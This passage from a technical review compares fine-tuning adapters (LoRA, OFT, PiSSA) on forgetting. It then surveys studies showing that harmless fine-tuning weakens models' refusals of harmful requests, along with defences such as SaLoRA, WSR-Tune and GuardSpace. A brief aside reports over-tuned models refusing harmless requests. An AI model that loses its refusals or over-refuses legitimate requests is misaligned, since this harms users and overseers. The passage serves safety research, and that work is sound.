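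To test this, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean, with rank-16 LoRA in the other layers and the head either frozen or trainable. They measured learning by how much the prediction error on Korean fell, and forgetting by how much it rose on English and code. Qwen uses the same table for input and output tokens, and making the head trainable separates the two. They therefore repeated the test on TinyLlama, where the tables are separate from the start. These are averages over three seeds, in nats:

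| Setup | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: learning | TinyLlama: forgetting | TinyLlama: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, head frozen | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| LoRA, head trainable | 2.82 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| LoRA, head trainable with higher ε | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning with higher ε in the head | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

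An increase of 0.12 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 11% less probability on average. An increase of 2.82 nats divides that probability by 17. LoRA with a trainable head forgot more than full fine-tuning because the LoRA runs used ten times the learning rate.

LoRA's low rank also limits forgetting at these high learning rates. Training all of TinyLlama except the head at LoRA's learning rate caused 5.13 nats of forgetting and made the model worse at Korean. At the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, freezing the head reduced forgetting from 0.36 to 0.19 nats and barely affected learning. That closed more than half of the gap in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which also learned 27% less than full fine-tuning with the head frozen.

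The explanation fits the 2024 finding that code causes more forgetting than mathematics. Han and colleagues counted how often the next token in their test text was rare in the new training text. With the Pythia models, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. The explanation may also help explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot about equally in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, which used plain gradient descent, where tiny gradients produce tiny steps, unlike with Adam.

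The head contributes much less to forgetting when the new training text uses familiar words. In two Pythia models instruction-tuned on English, freezing the head prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. A behavioral edit trained on English prompts would probably resemble this case more than the Korean one.

Comparisons between rotation and LoRA therefore need to freeze the same layers. If someone trained OFT with the head frozen and LoRA with it trainable, OFT could appear to forget many times less for a reason unrelated to rotation. Readers can detect such a mismatch from the number of trainable parameters. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the counts for Qwen are 20.19 million for rank-8 LoRA and 17.55 million for OFT. Both counts are consistent with adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix and none on the head, so the comparison between LoRA and OFT is fair in this respect,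 although the benchmark's comparisons with full fine-tuning are not.

### Direct comparisons with OFT

Qiu and colleagues state in their OFTv2 abstract that OFT prevents catastrophic forgetting. The two direct comparisons introduced at the start differ on whether OFT forgets less than LoRA.

In the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, whose team includes some of OFT's developers, these were the changes after supervised training, in percentage points:

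| Model and training data | OFT: new task | OFT: general ability | LoRA: new task | LoRA: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +11.6 | −2.6 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, about twice the parameters | +10.9 | −11.0 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | +2.3 | −4.6 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | +3.0 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −16.5 |

OFT did better on both measures in every row, so its better retention did not come merely from learning less. Zhao and colleagues ran OFTv2 three times on the first of these tasks and also report a loss of 2.6 points, so that result was probably not due to the choice of random seed. But OFT's advantage in retention shrank from 5.2 points to 1.1 when both methods had about twice as many parameters. LoRA also made Llama worse at the mathematics it was being trained on, which suggests that the shared learning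 rate did not suit LoRA.

Huang and colleagues think OFT forgets less because it preserves the arrangement of the model's internal states on general questions. They compared these states before and after training, ignoring any difference that a single rotation could undo. The remaining distortion was 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA. Across 20 checkpoints, distortion correlated with forgetting at 0.71. As with hyperspherical energy, the correlation may only reflect how much each model has changed.

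Another experiment shows how much distance from the original model matters. Reducing the rotations of the OFT model trained on mathematics, without any further training, raised its mathematics score from 46.9 to 48.1 and its general score from 44.4 to 47.5, slightly above the original model's 47.0. The full rotation was therefore larger than was best even for mathematics. Scaling back LoRA's update also recovered general ability.

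With each method's learning rate tuned, Li and colleagues found that LoRA forgot the least of six adapters in 9 of 12 settings. OFT forgot the least in one, the largest adapter size on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on code, these were the results for Llama:

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Rise in error on encyclopedia text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
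| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

OFT forgot more than twice as much as LoRA while learning about as well. Still, its 0.025-nat rise in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by only about 2.5%, so none of these adapters did much damage by this measure.

The difference was larger on image generators. Li and colleagues taught FLUX to draw 28 different objects and measured how much its pictures for unrelated prompts changed. At the largest adapter size, this drift was 16.1 for LoRA and 44.9 for OFT, although both drew the new objects about equally well. OFT had moved the weights much further, as described earlier. But at three of the four adapter sizes, OFT had lower error than LoRA on another measure of retention, removing noise from ordinary photographs. Which method forgets less therefore depends on how forgetting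 is defined, even within one experiment.

How much a model forgets can depend more on the training method than on the adapter. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics with reinforcement learning, general ability rose by 1.9 points with OFT, 1.7 with full fine-tuning and 1.3 with LoRA. On Llama, it fell by 3.0 points with OFT and 0.9 with LoRA. Preference tuning with LoRA also barely reduced performance on commonsense questions, as described earlier.

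## Keeping refusals intact through later fine-tuning

A model can lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests during later training. Developers usually teach refusal before release, and users then fine-tune the model on their own data, often with LoRA. Refusal would be a natural test of whether rotation protects what a model has learned, but nearly all the evidence concerns additive updates.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

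Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained four chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with no harmful content. They then gave the models harmful requests and had a classifier judge the responses. These are the percentages it judged unsafe, at adapter ranks 16 and 32:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 23.7 / 25.3 | 31.7 / 35.7 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
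| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 18.8 / 16.7 | 17.4 / 18.1 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 13.8 / 14.5 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 64.5 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 86.9 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA weakened refusals in every model. DoRA preserved refusals better than LoRA in four of the eight comparisons and worse in three. PiSSA did worse than LoRA in all eight, which fits its heavy forgetting in other experiments. But every method used a learning rate of 0.0002, and PiSSA often needs a much lower rate than LoRA.

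The damage also depends on the training data. When the team trained Llama-2 7B on commonsense questions instead, the share of unsafe responses rose only to between 2.9% and 10.1% with the three standard adapters.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can clearly weaken refusals, but other studies disagree about how general the problem is. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. But in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which also used Alpaca data and LoRA, only a 1-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful on average. Two 8-billion-parameter models changed little, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became less harmful. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that LoRA and (IA)³ each improved safety in six of eleven categories of harm.

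### How SaLoRA limits the damage

To find out why refusals weaken, the SaLoRA team trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful exchanges from Llama-2's internal states. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer, and the team concluded that LoRA disturbs the features that trigger refusals. This is plausible, but rotating the internal states would also make a fixed classifier fail, even though rotation preserves every angle between them. The drop therefore shows that the states changed, but the model may still distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

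SaLoRA keeps LoRA's additive form but filters its output. In simplified form,

W′ = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

U contains the 32 strongest directions in the layer's output when the model reads roughly 300 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. The factor I − UUᵀ removes anything the adapter would add along those directions. For example, if the only protected direction is (1, 0) and BA would add (3, 4) to an output, SaLoRA adds (0, 4).

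This is an orthogonal projection, not a rotation, because it shortens (3, 4) from length 5 to length 4. The adapter can still change the response to a harmful prompt along any unprotected direction.

SaLoRA kept unsafe responses below 5% on the three Llama models and still learned well. Its average accuracy on the commonsense questions was 62.3 to 65.7%, depending on rank, compared with 59.2 to 62.8% for LoRA. However, it learned less than plain LoRA unless A and B started from special values computed partly from the task data.

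SaLoRA did much worse in a later test. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found more unsafe responses with SaLoRA than with LoRA in nine of eleven comparisons. After training on school mathematics, for example, Llama-2 7B gave unsafe responses 30.8% of the time with SaLoRA and 25.9% with LoRA. These figures average one set of plain harmful requests with three adversarial sets, and models trained with either method refused nearly all the plain requests. SaLoRA's protection may therefore not extend reliably to adversarial prompts, although its creators' adversarial test on Llama-3.1 gave good results.

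### LoRA as a safety patch

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, used LoRA to add refusals instead of trying to protect existing ones. They trained three chat models on 4,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. They also tried full fine-tuning, both on the same safety data and with 12,000 general examples mixed in:

| Model and test | Before (%) | Full, safety data only (%) | Full, mixed data (%) | LoRA, safety data only (%) |
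|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe responses | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: general knowledge | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: unsafe responses | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: general knowledge | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: mathematics | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B: unsafe responses | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
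| Mistral 7B: general knowledge | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B: mathematics | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA removed most of the unsafe responses. Qwen's and Llama's scores fell by no more than about a point on either general test, but Mistral's general-knowledge score fell by 3.4 points.

The very low scores after full fine-tuning probably don't reflect lost knowledge. The team read the answers and found that these models often refused harmless requests. Full fine-tuning on safety data also removed more unsafe responses than LoRA, so a gentler run might have balanced safety and usefulness about as well as LoRA did. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) makes a similar case for LoRA in reasoning models.

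Mou and colleagues also added refusal training to Llama in three successive rounds. Unsafe responses fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while its general knowledge score fell by less than a point. They did not then train the patched models on an unrelated task, so it is unknown whether refusals added this way survive later fine-tuning better than the original ones.

### Measuring whether an update interferes

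Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the small overlap between its update and the directions the model already uses. They compute the singular value decomposition of the original matrix W and of the weight change ΔW, and take the eight strongest input directions of each. They measure similarity as the largest of the 64 cosines between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. In the matrices with the most overlap, this similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

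Low similarity could protect the model because an additive update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to the rows of A. If ordinary inputs lie mostly along W's strongest directions and A's rows are nearly perpendicular to those directions, the model's outputs for these inputs will barely change.

In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but it changed the model's internal states less on harmless prompts. This is good evidence that additive updates don't have to damage a model. Even a fairly large update can do little harm if it has little effect on how the model processes the inputs that matter.

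The similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because random directions also score low. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines is about 0.04. LoRA starts with random numbers in A, so it would score low even if training changed only B. Training seems to have some effect on the scores, though, because LoRA adapters trained on finance and code scored higher than the safety adapter and did more damage to general ability.

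The measure also uses only eight directions, and its result depends on that number. Comparing more directions than LoRA's rank sharply raises the similarity. The extra directions of ΔW have singular values of zero, so they have no effect on the model.

### WSR-Tune's change of coordinates

Kim and colleagues protect refusals by freezing some of the weights. They argue that freezing individual entries of the weight matrix W works poorly because each entry contributes to many behaviors, so their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites W in coordinates chosen from safety data.

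The method runs the model on harmful prompts with safe refusals and records the inputs x to each layer. If H is the matrix with these inputs as columns, the decomposition HHᵀ = UΛUᵀ gives perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the safety examples use them. WSR-Tune then computes

W̃ = WU

WSR-Tune multiplies W on the input side by an orthogonal matrix U, which resembles OFT, but it also rotates the inputs to match. Because (WU)(Uᵀx) = Wx, the rotation changes the numbers that describe the layer without changing what the model computes.

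Next, the method measures how sensitive the loss on safety examples is to each entry of W̃. It freezes the most sensitive 10% in each layer and trains the rest on the new task. In the original coordinates, the result is

W′ = W + DUᵀ

where D is the trained change, with zeros in the frozen positions. The update is therefore additive, and nothing forces it to preserve the singular values or the angles between neurons.

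Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2) and the safety examples all point along (0.6, 0.8). The neuron's output for the input (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2. In the new coordinates, its weights are 2.2 along the safety direction and 0.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). WSR-Tune can freeze the 2.2 and let training raise the 0.4 to 1.4. The ordinary weights become (0.2, 2.6), and the output for the safety input is still 2.2, although the weight vector is now longer. Freezing the larger ordinary weight instead and raising the other by 1 gives (2, 2) and changes the output to 2.8.

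Kim and colleagues first tested WSR-Tune on a Llama-2 7B model that they had trained to refuse. After task training with nothing frozen, an average of 53.84% of responses were unsafe. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of ordinary weights reduced this to 33.95%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.67% with only 10% frozen.

### Task scores and the LoRA version

WSR-LoRA applies the same idea to an adapter. It starts from the principal components of W, as PiSSA does, rewrites A in the safety coordinates, and freezes the most sensitive 30% of entries in both factors, A and B. Its guarantee is weaker than WSR-Tune's because the update depends on the product of A and B, so training can still change a frozen entry's effect by changing the other factor.

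The main tests used six chat models. The Llama-3 models trained on competition mathematics and the others on school mathematics. The arrows show the change from standard training to the protected version:

| Model | Full → WSR-Tune: unsafe (%) | Full → WSR-Tune: task (%) | LoRA → WSR-LoRA: unsafe (%) | LoRA → WSR-LoRA: task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.8 → 6.9 | 41.2 → 39.0 | 25.9 → 7.4 | 36.2 → 33.5 |
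| Llama-2 13B | 10.0 → 1.4 | 45.9 → 49.6 | 21.6 → 3.0 | 48.6 → 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 8.7 → 6.4 | 21.5 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 6.8 | 24.8 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.3 → 5.6 | 12.1 → 13.7 | 5.8 → 4.2 | 25.3 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 → 2.7 | 67.3 → 70.8 | 3.1 → 3.0 | 71.2 → 73.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 5.4 → 5.0 | 69.8 → 70.8 | 12.9 → 5.2 | 70.7 → 70.8 |

Unsafe responses fell in all twelve comparisons, though only slightly where standard training had done little damage to refusals. WSR-Tune also improved task accuracy on five of the six models. WSR-LoRA improved accuracy on three models and lowered it on three, with the largest losses on the Llama-2 models, where it protected refusals most.

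Some baselines look weak. Llama-3.1 8B scored 12.1% on its task after full fine-tuning but 25.3% with LoRA, so the full fine-tuning was probably poorly tuned. On news classification, WSR-LoRA didn't reduce unsafe responses, with a rate of 8.0% compared with 7.5% for LoRA.

### Safety data or rotation

WSR-Tune uses safety data both to choose the coordinates and to decide what to freeze. An ablation on Llama-2 7B partly separates the two:

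| Version | Unsafe responses (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Safety-relevant weights frozen, ordinary coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Safety-relevant weights frozen, new coordinates | 6.9 | 39.0 |

In this experiment, freezing the right weights in ordinary coordinates achieved most of the reduction in unsafe responses. Using the new coordinates lowered the rate by another 2.3 points but also lowered task accuracy by 1.4 points. The new coordinates helped much more in the first experiment, by 19 points, perhaps because that model had more safe behavior that fine-tuning could remove.

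A gap of 2.3 points could easily be noise, since the experiments used a single random seed. Also applying a random rotation to the output side, which adds no information about safety, raised unsafe responses from 6.9% to 8.2%. Choosing the coordinates from half of the safety data gave 8.8%, but using only a quarter gave 6.1%.

Freezing 1% of the new coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with 6.8% unsafe responses. The new coordinates may therefore help even without freezing. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, which scales the step for each coefficient separately, so changing the coefficients changes the path of training. With plain gradient descent, the new coordinates would make no difference if nothing were frozen, because the rotation cancels out when one converts the update back. Kim and colleagues did not test the new coordinates with nothing frozen, or random input coordinates with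 the same freezing rule.

Some direct evidence suggests that the safety coordinates make the freezing more selective. On new examples, the frozen coefficients covered 53% of the squared size of the inputs for safety prompts and 36% for mathematics, compared with 32% and 29% in ordinary coordinates.

GuardSpace, which doesn't use rotation, gives clearer evidence for the value of safety data. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaces LoRA's BA with BAP, where P removes the input directions that harmful prompts use. The adapter therefore adds almost nothing when the model processes such a prompt, much as AlphaEdit is meant to leave old facts unchanged. GuardSpace also initializes A and B from the parts of W that matter least for safety.

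The team trained Llama-2 7B on mathematics data with 10% unsafe examples mixed in. The share of unsafe responses was 56.0% with LoRA, 52.0% with only the special starting point, 5.2% with only the projection and 3.6% with both. Task accuracy was 28.0% with both parts and 23.8% with LoRA. The projection needed enough safety data. Unsafe responses were 24.8% when the team built it from 120 harmful prompts and about 4 to 6% with more than 220. On purely harmless mathematics data, GuardSpace reduced unsafe responses from 8.8% to 2.8%.

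*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) also protects refusals without rotating the weights. It penalizes changes to internal states along refusal-related directions, which lowers task scores somewhat.

None of the studies introducing these methods includes an orthogonal adapter as a baseline. Kim and colleagues cite PSOFT, which rotates within the principal subspace, but don't test it. No published study appears to have measured whether OFT or related methods preserve refusals better than LoRA does.

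Ordinary OFT has no mechanism that specifically protects refusals. Its rotation changes a layer's output by W(R − I)x, whether the input x comes from a harmful prompt or a harmless one. But one could restrict R to rotate only directions orthogonal to the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce. Then Rx = x for those prompts, and the layer's output would stay the same, as it does with GuardSpace's projection.

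Comparing that restricted rotation with GuardSpace would isolate any benefit of rotation if both methods protected the same directions and learned the task equally well. Repeating both with the same number of randomly chosen protected directions would measure how much the safety data helps.
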